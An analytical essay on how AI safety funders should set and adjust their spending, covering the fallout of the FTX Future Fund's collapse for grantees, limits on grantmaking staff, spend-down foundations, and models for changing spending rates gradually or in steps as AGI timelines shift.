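The staff thought few of the regrants looked wasteful. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without relying much on the regrantor's opinion. The other 20%, about $6 million, depended more on the regrantors' judgement. The fund planned a more systematic review of the programme in October, a month before FTX failed, so this evidence on quality is mostly the staff's impression after less than four months.

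### What happened to the grantees

By 1 September 2022 FTX's Future Fund had committed over $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. That day five people from the fund, including William MacAskill and Leopold Aschenbrenner, announced that they had resigned and that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg for *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* that about $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. If the total was still close to $210 million, grantees lost more than 40% of what the fund had promised them.

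One of them was Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just started a four-year PhD at Cambridge on the philosophy of computer science. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that Kettnaker had won a $158,000 grant to cover his fees and living costs, but the money hadn't arrived by November. His college gave him until the end of January to find another funder. He couldn't find one and left the day after the deadline.

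Grantees who had already received their money worried that they would have to give it back. To repay creditors, a bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments that the company made shortly before it failed, which is known as a clawback. The pandemic charity 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 in August 2022 and decided not to spend it for the time being. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from a company that was now part of the bankruptcy.

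The FTX estate's lawyers listed over 1,200 charitable donations and went after the largest first. They collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the independent examiner's findings, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. They decided that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than they were worth, but by then many people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruism projects, paid back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The University of Toronto prepared to return a grant of nearly $500,000 in full, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*.

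The FTX estate's deadline for filing clawback claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. After that, most grantees the estate hadn't sued were safe, at least under American law. Some had spent two years not knowing whether they could keep money they needed for salaries.

Clawbacks are the part of this episode least likely to happen again. If a donor's AI shares crash, nobody can normally demand back the grants it has already paid, so prompt payment protects grantees against a crash even though it didn't protect them against fraud. The unpaid $90 million illustrates a more general risk, which is that a multi-year promise is only as safe as the donor's assets unless the donor sets the money aside in something stable when it makes the promise.

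Two organisations avoided the problem by declining grants. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither told Bloomberg why. A lawyer told Bloomberg that charities couldn't be expected to find a fraud that large professional investors had missed. Charities can still ask a donor how much of a promised grant is already in the bank.

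### How the other funders reacted

Open Philanthropy paused new longtermist commitments within days of the first bad news about FTX, though it kept its existing promises and still considered urgent requests. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* argued for raising the funding bar both because Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen and because many of FTX's grantees would now come to it for money.

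To find the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, plus some from FTX-affiliated funders, by asking which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. They then looked at how far down the list different budgets would reach. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants, by value, clearly met the new bar, and up to 70% met it under some conditions. Open Philanthropy gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate. Despite the higher bar, it expected its total spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their funder.

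Open Philanthropy set the budget by a rule of thumb. Staff calculated the yearly spending that would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years, then chose a funding bar at which spending could still roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace. At a 5% return, a 20-year spend-down takes about 8% of the starting capital each year, so Open Philanthropy was planning to spend roughly 4%. This is close to the 5% given by the hazard formula, assuming logarithmic returns and Metaculus's October 2022 median of 2040. One reader asked at the time whether 20 to 50 years was too conservative, since many people's AI timelines had already shortened. Staff had also tried to estimate each grant's value in terms of existential risk, but didn't find the results convincing enough to act on.

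Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should temporarily spend more, because the people and project ideas were still there and the Future Fund had already vetted them, so an extra dollar would do more good than usual. Others replied that the weakest FTX-funded projects should close, perhaps with three months of funding to help staff find new jobs. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply and spent $753,162 on helping individuals change careers, less than 1% of the $90 million. Open Philanthropy funded some of the affected organisations separately.

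The readers' argument is the reverse of the dilution argument for giving before new donors arrive. If a field loses a third of its yearly funding and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does 1.5 times as much good as before. A donor who expects a 10% chance of such a loss gains only about 5% on average by holding a dollar in reserve for it. This is about the same as a year of ordinary investment returns, so the chance of a collapse isn't a strong reason to hold back a large part of a fund.

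Small funders had less room to adjust. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Its managers raised the bar for funding at the end of 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The new bar would have excluded 28% of the fund's grants from earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund had about a month's spending in reserve and had put on hold the bottom 40% of the grants that met the new bar. The fund's departing chair recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that each decision was also harder because rejected applicants had fewer other places to seek funding. At least one manager was too busy with the aftermath of FTX to help much.

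OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, so AI safety was short of money while public interest in AI grew rapidly. One of the people Chen consulted this autumn suggested that a crash in AI companies' value might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI slowed down. This could be true of a crash caused by disappointing technology, but FTX's collapse had nothing to do with how well AI was working.

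### Too few grantmakers

Better-established donors are funding the current expansion, and its most obvious limit is grantmaking staff. In early 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants full time. If they handle the roughly $1.8 billion that the main funders expect to give this year, each will be responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million.

In a recruitment post in May, Coefficient Giving estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. Hiring one person fewer usually delays that money by a year. Under the hazard formula, with the recent Metaculus median and a 5% return, a year's delay reduces the money's value by roughly 14%, or about $4 million on $30 million. This is far more than any grantmaker's salary, although it assumes that the missing grants would have been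 as good as the others.

Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned. It extended the deadline for the May round because too few people had applied. Some of its best hires came straight from university and were directing large sums in grants within 18 months, but it can hire only so many new graduates before it needs more experienced managers. Its technical safety team roughly tripled in size in the year its grants more than tripled, which fits the claim that it was short of people rather than good projects.

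The critic who had named five organisations that could use more money doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires its recommenders for only a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The critic argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that much of the new staff's time would go into finding gaps in the field, designing organisations to fill them and persuading people to run them, which takes far longer per dollar than judging applications. Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to free staff for this work.

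Both may be right. Established groups that need another $10 million could probably get it faster through temporary recommenders, but somebody still has to start new organisations. A funder with short timelines should probably do more of both, since an organisation that opens in 2028 may have little time to be useful.

Small projects can also miss out on funding when a funder's money grows faster than its staff. At the Future Fund, grants under $50,000 made up 45% of all grants but less than 2% of the money. A busy grantmaker who has to move $30 million tends to avoid such small grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a public database of AI safety projects, points out that many early projects are too small for the established funders or unknown to them, and that outsiders can't tell which ones need $30,000 to survive another quarter.

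### Faster decisions

Coefficient has also tried to help each grantmaker make more grants. It shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Its showcase example is a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

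| Funder and grant | Size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, regranting | $180,000 on average | usually within 72 hours |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to early 2023 | $37,000 on average | 29 days (median) |
| Coefficient Giving, Tsimerman's institute | $10m | 12 days |
| Coefficient Giving, Resolution | $160m | six weeks |

Large grants don't have to take much longer than small ones, because much of the work is judging the people, and a funder may already know whether a famous researcher is good. The people involved in the two Coefficient grants wanted to advertise them, so an average grant may well take longer.

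It's too early to know whether faster grants are worse. Most of them are only months old, and the people best placed to judge them are the ones who made them. One reader of the recruitment post urged care, citing an old Coefficient grant to OpenAI that the reader thought looked terrible in hindsight. More weeks of investigation might not have prevented that mistake, because avoiding it would have required a good forecast of how OpenAI would behave years later.

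### Project Tailwind and Resolution

In September, Coefficient Giving began Project Tailwind, a search for founders meant to increase the number of organisations worth funding. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with industries that have institutions for catching failures, such as aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. People have only recently started to build anything similar for AI.

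The Future Fund tried something like this in 2022. It advertised its open call widely, hoping to attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the applications it liked came from people already working in its areas or in the effective altruism community. It also received fewer proposals for very large projects than it had hoped. Project Tailwind could do better because Coefficient is approaching people at AI companies, who know much more about the subject than the average founder did in 2022. This is a guess, since the project has been running for only three months.

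Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, is the largest test of whether a new organisation can use a great deal of money quickly. It works on rigorous methods for making AI systems do what people want, partly by using AI to automate the research. Resolution can count on $108 million of its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

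This seems a sensible way to fund something that might grow quickly. If Resolution can't find enough good researchers, about a third of the money stays available for other grants, and Resolution has less reason to hire people it doesn't really want. But Coefficient is its only funder, and Resolution plans to look for others once it has some results. Until then it is as dependent on one donor as Kettnaker was, though Coefficient is a much sounder donor than Kettnaker's.

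Resolution also says it pays well above the norms for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. Higher pay could attract people who would otherwise work at those companies, but it also reduces how much research a bigger budget buys. An organisation that doubles its budget and raises pay by 30% can employ only 54% more people. If every safety group raises pay to compete for the same few researchers, the field spends more and gets little more work done.

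Pay is also hard to cut later. Oliver Habryka, a Long-Term Future Fund manager, had been setting grantees' stipends about 30% below what they could earn in industry. After FTX failed, he wondered whether the fund should pay much less and accept losing some talented people, so that projects could survive the next funding shock. He remained very unsure, because growing concern about AI might bring in new money, or enough new people to lower wages.

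Coefficient warns global health applicants that its extra giving there is temporary, so they can hire on fixed contracts and look for other donors early (Budiman, 2026, *Request for Proposals*). It hasn't given AI safety groups the same warning.

### Foundations that chose an end date

A few foundations have given their grantees much longer notice. Chuck Feeney put nearly all of his duty-free fortune into the Atlantic Philanthropies, whose board decided in 2002 to spend everything. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. Grantees therefore had about 14 years' warning before the last grants, and the foundation had four more years to pay out and supervise what it had promised. Some of its last large commitments went to fellowship programmes meant to continue after it closed.

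John M. Olin, an American manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition, wanted his foundation to close for a different reason. He feared that later trustees would drift from his values. Olin died in 1982 and the foundation closed in 2005, after giving about $370 million, much of it to conservative scholars and to the study of law and economics at leading universities. A deadline is useful to a donor with this worry even if the work isn't urgent.

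The largest case has only just begun. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next 20 years and close at the end of 2045, instead of several decades after its founders' deaths. It gave away about $100 billion in its first 25 years, so its average yearly giving will rise from about $4 billion to about $10 billion. But it had already planned a yearly budget of about $9 billion by 2026, so its spending needs to grow only modestly after that.

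On a long schedule, the spending rate can rise steeply without any increase in the yearly budget. If a fund earns 5% a year and makes equal payments at the end of each year, its payment is this share of the capital it has left:

| Years until closing | Share of remaining capital paid that year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 2 | 54% |

A foundation on a 20-year schedule eventually spends 28% of its remaining capital in a year because that capital has shrunk, while the budget its staff and grantees see stays the same. A funder starting a four-year schedule now has to spend 28% of a full fund in its first year, about 3.5 times what the same fund would spend in the first year of a 20-year schedule. It has to expand quickly and then stop, so it faces the hiring problems of 2026 and the closing problems of Atlantic within a few years of each other.

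Atlantic also had time before 2016 for several rounds of making a three-year grant, seeing how it turned out and applying the lesson to later grants. A four-year fund has time for about one. Many of Atlantic's grantees were universities with other income, so they could survive its departure more easily than a new AI safety group with a single funder could.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that Atlantic knew when it would close, while an AI safety funder that spends down by the end of 2030 is relying on a forecast. The recent Metaculus median implies nearly an even chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. If several large funders chose the same date, their grantees would all lose funding at once, and unlike in 2022, there might be no large funder left to apply to. Six months of closing grants for a field that spends $1.8 billion a year would cost $900 million, which the funders would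 have to set aside from the start.

Long grants are also awkward for a fund that is winding down. A fund that closes in 2030 has to pay in advance for the last year of a four-year PhD that starts in autumn 2027. Atlantic left four years between its last grant and its closure for obligations like this. A fund spending down over four years could leave the same gap only by making all its grants at the start.

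## When timelines shift, should spending change in steps or by increments?

A funder that plans to spend everything by 2030 has to revisit the plan whenever its AI timeline changes. It can switch immediately to the new best spending rate or move part of the way each year. The better choice depends on how much the funder loses by spending at the wrong rate and how much it loses by changing the rate (the adjustment cost).

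### What a better forecast is worth

In December 2022 Cook extended the 2022 spending model to a funder that is torn between two timelines. One has a median of 2027 and the other uses Metaculus's median at the time, 2039. For a problem of medium difficulty, the model gives these chances that AGI goes well, marked down slightly for other risks:

| Schedule | If the 2027 timeline is right | If the 2039 timeline is right |
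|---|---|---|
| Best for the 2027 timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for the 2039 timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

In the table, a funder that was sure AGI would arrive in 2039 and becomes sure of 2027 raises its chance of success by 20% if it changes its spending schedule. A funder that moves from 2027 to 2039 gains 35%. Cook's summary seems to swap the two directions, since it gives a 40% gain for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for the reverse. The detailed results agree with the table. They show the largest gains for funders that were wrongly confident in short timelines, especially if the problem is hard, because these funders spend heavily in the first few years and have little left by the time AGI is likely to arrive.

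In the capacity-based version of the model, the gains are 18% and 45%. Cook was less confident in the figures from both versions than in the spending results published that October.

Small changes in a funder's timelines matter much less. Cook found little or no gain when the funder's credence in the short timeline changes by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it moves from 40% to 60%. The latter change moves the median of the combined forecast from roughly 2031 to roughly 2029, which most people would consider a large shift. A two-year move probably matters more today, when the median is four years away, than it did in 2022.

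Cook also thought that in 2022 the field was spending less than even the 2039 timeline justified, so funders should have spent faster whichever timeline they believed. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, so that conclusion is less reliable now.

### Why small errors cost little

The hazard formula produces the same pattern. Suppose a funder with logarithmic returns and a 1% discount rate is unsure whether the median arrival date is three years away or ten. It would spend 24% a year if it were sure of three years and 8% if it were sure of ten.

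| Credence in the three-year median | Best starting rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 75% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 100% | 24% |

When the funder's credence rises from 40% to 60%, its best spending rate rises from 11% to 13%. If it keeps to its old schedule, the loss is equivalent to about 1% of its fund. If it is wrongly certain of the ten-year median and never corrects the mistake, the loss is equivalent to 36% of the fund. If it is wrongly certain of the three-year median, the loss is equivalent to 60%.

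Small errors in the spending rate do little harm. At the best rate, the last dollar does as much good now as it would later, so moving a few dollars either way hardly changes the total. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error. If the best rate is 20%, always spending 18% is equivalent to losing 0.5% of the fund, 16% to losing 2.3%, and 10% to losing 18%.

According to *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption* (Cochrane, 1988), consumers who spend their current income instead of following the best plan also lose little, between about 1 cent and $1 a quarter. An AI safety funder has more to lose, because one change in its timeline can triple its best spending rate.

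The table also gives a reason to move gradually even when nothing is lost by changing the rate. People rarely go from 0% to 100% credence overnight, and a funder at 50% credence should spend 12%, only a quarter of the way from 8% to 24%. It should stay closer to the lower rate because permanently overspending is the worse mistake in this example.

### What it costs to change the rate

Some adjustment costs are about the same for a small change as for a large one. A funder that resets its funding bar has to review its strategy, compare past grants and explain the new bar to applicants, whether spending goes up by 10% or doubles. Other costs rise faster than the size of the change. A grantmaking team can probably handle 20% more money with some overtime, but if the budget triples, it has to hire and train people and find organisations that can grow as fast. Economists often model these costs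 as proportional to the square of the change, so a change twice as large costs four times as much.

The best policy can depend on how the cost of changing the spending rate varies with the size of the change. In a hypothetical example, a funder spends 8% of its capital a year, and its best rate over the next four years turns out to be 12%, 10%, 25% and 25%. It could match the best rate every year, close half the gap every year, or wait until the gap exceeds five percentage points and then close it completely.

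| Year | Target | Match the target | Close half the gap | Move only for gaps above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 21.25% | 25% |

The first row below shows the total loss over the four years if each year's loss from being at the wrong rate is the square of the remaining gap, in percentage points. The other rows add a penalty of 15 for each change, the square of each change, or both.

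| Total cost | Match the target | Close half the gap | Move only for gaps above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps alone | 0 | 74.3 | 20 |
| With 15 per change | 45 | 119.3 | 35 |
| With squared changes | 245 | 148.6 | 309 |
| With both | 290 | 193.6 | 324 |

When each change carries a fixed penalty, the threshold rule has the lowest total penalty and closing half the gap has the highest. The ranking reverses when the penalty is the square of the change, because the threshold rule makes a single 17-point jump, which adds 289 instead of 15. For a funder facing both kinds of penalty, the threshold rule does better than closing half the gap only if the penalty for each squared point of change is less than about 0.4 times the penalty for a squared point of gap.

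### Closing part of the gap each year

Half isn't quite the best share to close. Let k be the cost of a squared point of change, relative to a squared point of gap. If the target stays where it is and the funder looks far ahead, a gap of g points will cost it a·g² in total, where a² + a = k. The best rule then closes a/k of the gap each year, which works out as

(√(1 + 4k) − 1) / (2k)

In the example above, k is 1 and the funder should close about 62% of the gap each year. It should close 39% if changes cost four times as much, and 83% if they cost a quarter as much.

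Investors face a similar problem, because large trades move prices against them. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, show that when trading costs grow with the square of the trade, investors should move a fixed fraction of the way in each period toward a weighted average of today's best portfolio and the portfolios they expect to want later. In a test on commodity futures, this strategy earned about 20% more return for its risk, after costs, than the best strategy based only on the next period.

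If the funder in the example had known that its target would jump in year 3, it would have started early, spending about 11%, 14%, 21% and 23%. In year 2 it would have spent four percentage points more than its target. With squared-change costs, its total would have been 107 instead of 148.6.

A funder can't normally foresee changes in its own beliefs. Cook points out that the expected change in someone's credence has to be zero. A funder that expects to have shorter timelines next year should shorten them now. It can still prepare for a change that might happen, for example by hiring grantmakers before it needs them.

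Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen also find that investors should respond more strongly to signals that last. If a signal will soon fade, the investor pays to trade on it and then pays again to trade back. For an AI safety funder, a measured speed-up in AI research is probably a longer-lasting signal than forecasters' mood in the week after an impressive model comes out.

### Waiting for a large gap

When each change has a fixed cost, a funder should ignore small gaps and close large ones completely. Suppose the target wanders at random and typically moves by σ points a year, and each change costs K. If the funder moves whenever the gap reaches b points, it makes a change every b²/σ² years on average, so changes cost Kσ²/b² a year. The squared gap averages b²/6. The sum of the two is smallest when

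b = (6Kσ²)^(1/4)

With K = 15 and σ = 5, the threshold is about 7 points. If each change cost a sixteenth as much, the threshold would still be about 3.5 points. Small gaps do so little harm that even a small cost of changing is a good reason to tolerate a fairly large gap.

The same fourth root appears in the model in *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (Cohen, Henckel and colleagues, 2018). In this model, a decision-maker keeps learning about an unknown quantity and pays a fixed cost each time it changes the estimate it acts on. In the simplest case, it should keep the old estimate until the best new one is more than a certain number of standard errors away, which is the same as waiting until a standard statistical test rejects the old estimate. As evidence accumulates and the new estimate becomes more precise, smaller differences justify a change.

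A drawback of threshold rules is that a temporary shift in timelines can change spending permanently, which economists call hysteresis. Dixit's *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991) shows that this matters even when decisions are only slightly costly to reverse. If a brief scare pushed spending from 8% to 25% and the funder's target then settled at 21%, a five-point threshold would leave spending at 25% for good.

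Factories behave somewhat like this. Caballero, Engel and Haltiwanger report earlier research in which threshold models explained investment in American manufacturing much better than models of smooth adjustment. In *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006) found that the plants they studied made investments worth more than 20% of their existing capital in nearly a fifth of yearly observations. These bursts accounted for about half of all investment. A model with both kinds of adjustment cost fitted the data best.

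Funders probably face both kinds of cost too. But none of these studies compares steps with increments in philanthropy, and funders shouldn't necessarily do what factory owners do. A company can buy a second machine much faster than a funder can train a second team of grantmakers, so squared costs may matter more to the funder.

### Commitments that can't be undone

A funder can't take back a grant it has paid, and it can't easily close an institute that it promised to support for five years. So far we have assumed that it can reverse any change at a cost. When it can't, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because the funder may learn something that would have changed its decision.

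*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86.

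The option to wait is worth less if the opportunity might disappear. If the chance of losing it during the year were more than 22%, Pindyck's company should build now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an irreversible investment should be made only when the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

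In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) calculate how much a project must be worth, relative to its cost, before a company should invest. In one of their examples, the interest rate is 2% and the project's value rises or falls by about 14% in a typical year, with no overall trend. The company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If there is a constant yearly chance that the opportunity becomes worthless, that chance is added to the interest rate.

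AI timelines can supply the yearly chance in this formula. In October 2022, the median was 18 years away, which gives a yearly chance of about 4% and lowers the required value from 2 times the cost to 1.5 times. The recent Metaculus median gives a yearly chance of about 18% and lowers the required value to 1.25 times the cost. For a funder, the cost of a commitment is the good that the same money could do elsewhere. A new institute that looks 30% better than the alternatives would therefore have fallen short of the required value in 2022 but exceeds it now.

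The result from the retirement models above, that the prospect of better information is no reason to spend less if η is 1 or more, applies to spending that can be adjusted from year to year. A retiree who spends a little more this year can spend a little less next year, and so can a funder that makes many one-year grants. Option value matters for large commitments that tie up money for several years. A funder could therefore raise its yearly budget at once and still be careful about five-year promises.

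Delaying spending can also be irreversible. If AGI arrives in 2028, nobody can go back and do the research that a funder decided not to pay for in 2027.

### Is the news real?

Since October 2022, the Metaculus median for AGI has moved much earlier, then later, then earlier again. The table shows the spending that the hazard formula implies at each reading, assuming logarithmic returns and a 1% discount rate, and what two cautious funders would have done if they had checked the median only at those times.

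| Reading | Recommended rate | Close half the gap | Move only for gaps above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| February 2025 | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| February 2026 | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| End of 2026 | 19% | 15% | 14% |

Both cautious funders ignored most of the reversal in 2026 and ended up spending at almost the same rate. Their rates are now four or five percentage points too low, and staying there would cost each the equivalent of a little over 3% of its fund. The funder with the threshold rule reached 14% almost two years earlier, so it would have done more good if the first reading was right and wasted more if it was wrong.

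The case for increments is stronger when news about timelines is unreliable. Suppose the 25% target in year 3 of the invented example was a false alarm, the right rate was still 10%, and the funder learned this in year 4. Measured against the right rate, with a fixed cost of 15 per change, matching the target costs 285 and the threshold rule costs 275. Closing half the gap costs 119.3, the same as when the news was real. The threshold rule has a lower expected cost than closing half the gap only if the chance that the news is real is above about 65%.

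A funder can be too cautious, though, if it counts the same doubt twice. If it thinks a forecast may be a false alarm, it should work out what it now believes about timelines and base its spending target on that. If it then closes only half the gap between its current spending and that target because the forecast might be wrong, it will lag behind even when the evidence is good. Coefficient's slow growth before 2025, followed by a jump, looks a bit like this, although its bad year in 2022 and trouble with hiring also explain part of the delay.

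Reacting a year late costs a funder about as much as overreacting for a year. If the best spending rate has risen from 8% to 24%, a funder that stays at 8% for one more year before moving loses the equivalent of about 9% of its fund. If the best rate is still 8%, a funder that spends 24% for a year before going back loses about 7%. The gap is much wider for permanent mistakes, with a loss of 36% from spending too slowly and 60% from spending too quickly. A fast response to short timelines is therefore much safer for a funder that is willing to reverse it. These figures leave out the harm to grantees that hire people one year and have to lay them off the next.

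When several forecasters change their timelines together, the shift may also be weaker evidence than it looks. If they all changed their minds because of the same estimate of how fast one AI company is progressing, a funder has only one new piece of evidence. If that estimate turns out to be wrong, all the forecasts will move back at once.

### Combining steps and increments

Universities use formulas that change spending gradually. As of 2015, Yale set its yearly endowment spending at 80% of the previous year's amount plus 20% of what a fixed rate would give on the endowment's value two years earlier, according to the Yale Daily News. The University of Pennsylvania's *1605 Spending Rule* (1986) also smooths out short-term market moves. These formulas protect budgets from swings in the stock market, and they suit institutions that expect to exist in a hundred years.

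An AI safety funder that closed a fifth of the gap between its current and target spending rates each year would adjust too slowly. If its target rose from 8% to 25%, it would reach only 18% after four years, by which time the recent Metaculus median will have passed. But it could use a slow rule for part of its budget. Suppose a funder with $10 billion thinks the three-year and ten-year medians are equally likely to be right. It should spend about $1.2 billion in the first year. It could commit $800 million of this to long grants, since it would spend that much even if it were sure of the ten-year median, and give the other $400 million in one-year grants. It could also prepare another $1.2 billion of grants to make if it became convinced of the three-year median.

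That preparation would take staff time, and some of it would probably be wasted, but it would make a later increase cheaper. If it cut the cost of a given change by three quarters, the best share of the gap to close each year would rise from 62% to 83%.

A funder can also keep flexibility within individual grants by making part of the money conditional, as Coefficient did with Resolution. Resolution can plan for the conditions in its grant, which a grantee couldn't do if the money depended on the Metaculus forecast moving to 2029. A funder that wants to link payments to timelines should probably do so across its whole budget and give each grantee plenty of notice.

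A funder could also decide in advance which events would change its spending rate. For example, it could agree to double its budget if its median timeline falls below four years and to cut the budget back only if the median rises above seven. The gap between the two triggers would stop it from switching back and forth with every update. Agreeing on the response beforehand would also save some of the work of a strategy review, and might make it harder for staff to explain away news they don't like.

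Triggers should use the number of years left rather than a calendar date. With a constant hazard rate and no news, the median date moves a year later every year. If the Metaculus median were still November 2030 at the end of 2027, AGI would be a year closer and the hazard formula would give 25% instead of 19%, but a trigger based on a change in the date would not go off.

The trigger could also require the forecast to stay below the line for two quarters in a row. If the best rate has really gone from 8% to 24%, a three-month wait costs the equivalent of about 2.5% of the fund. The wait is worthwhile when false alarms are common, but not if the funder already has good evidence from other sources. Another reason to let people overrule a trigger is that, as Forethought points out, a timeline's importance depends on what a funder could achieve in it as well as on its probability.

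When a funder makes multi-year grants, a step in its commitments changes its payments in increments. Suppose a funder has been committing $300 million a year in three-year grants, paid in equal yearly installments, and jumps to committing $900 million a year. Its payments rise from $300 million to $500 million in the first year, $700 million in the second, and $900 million in the third. If it later cuts its commitments, its payments fall just as gradually, which gives grantees time to find other money.

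The drawback is that much of the money is already promised when the next forecast arrives. A review halfway through each grant would free some of it, but only if the funder is willing to stop paying. If a funder can end a three-year grant after 18 months because its timelines have lengthened, a careful grantee will treat it as an 18-month grant and hire accordingly. A review that looks only at how the work is going gives the funder less flexibility, but lets a grantee that does good work rely on the full three years.
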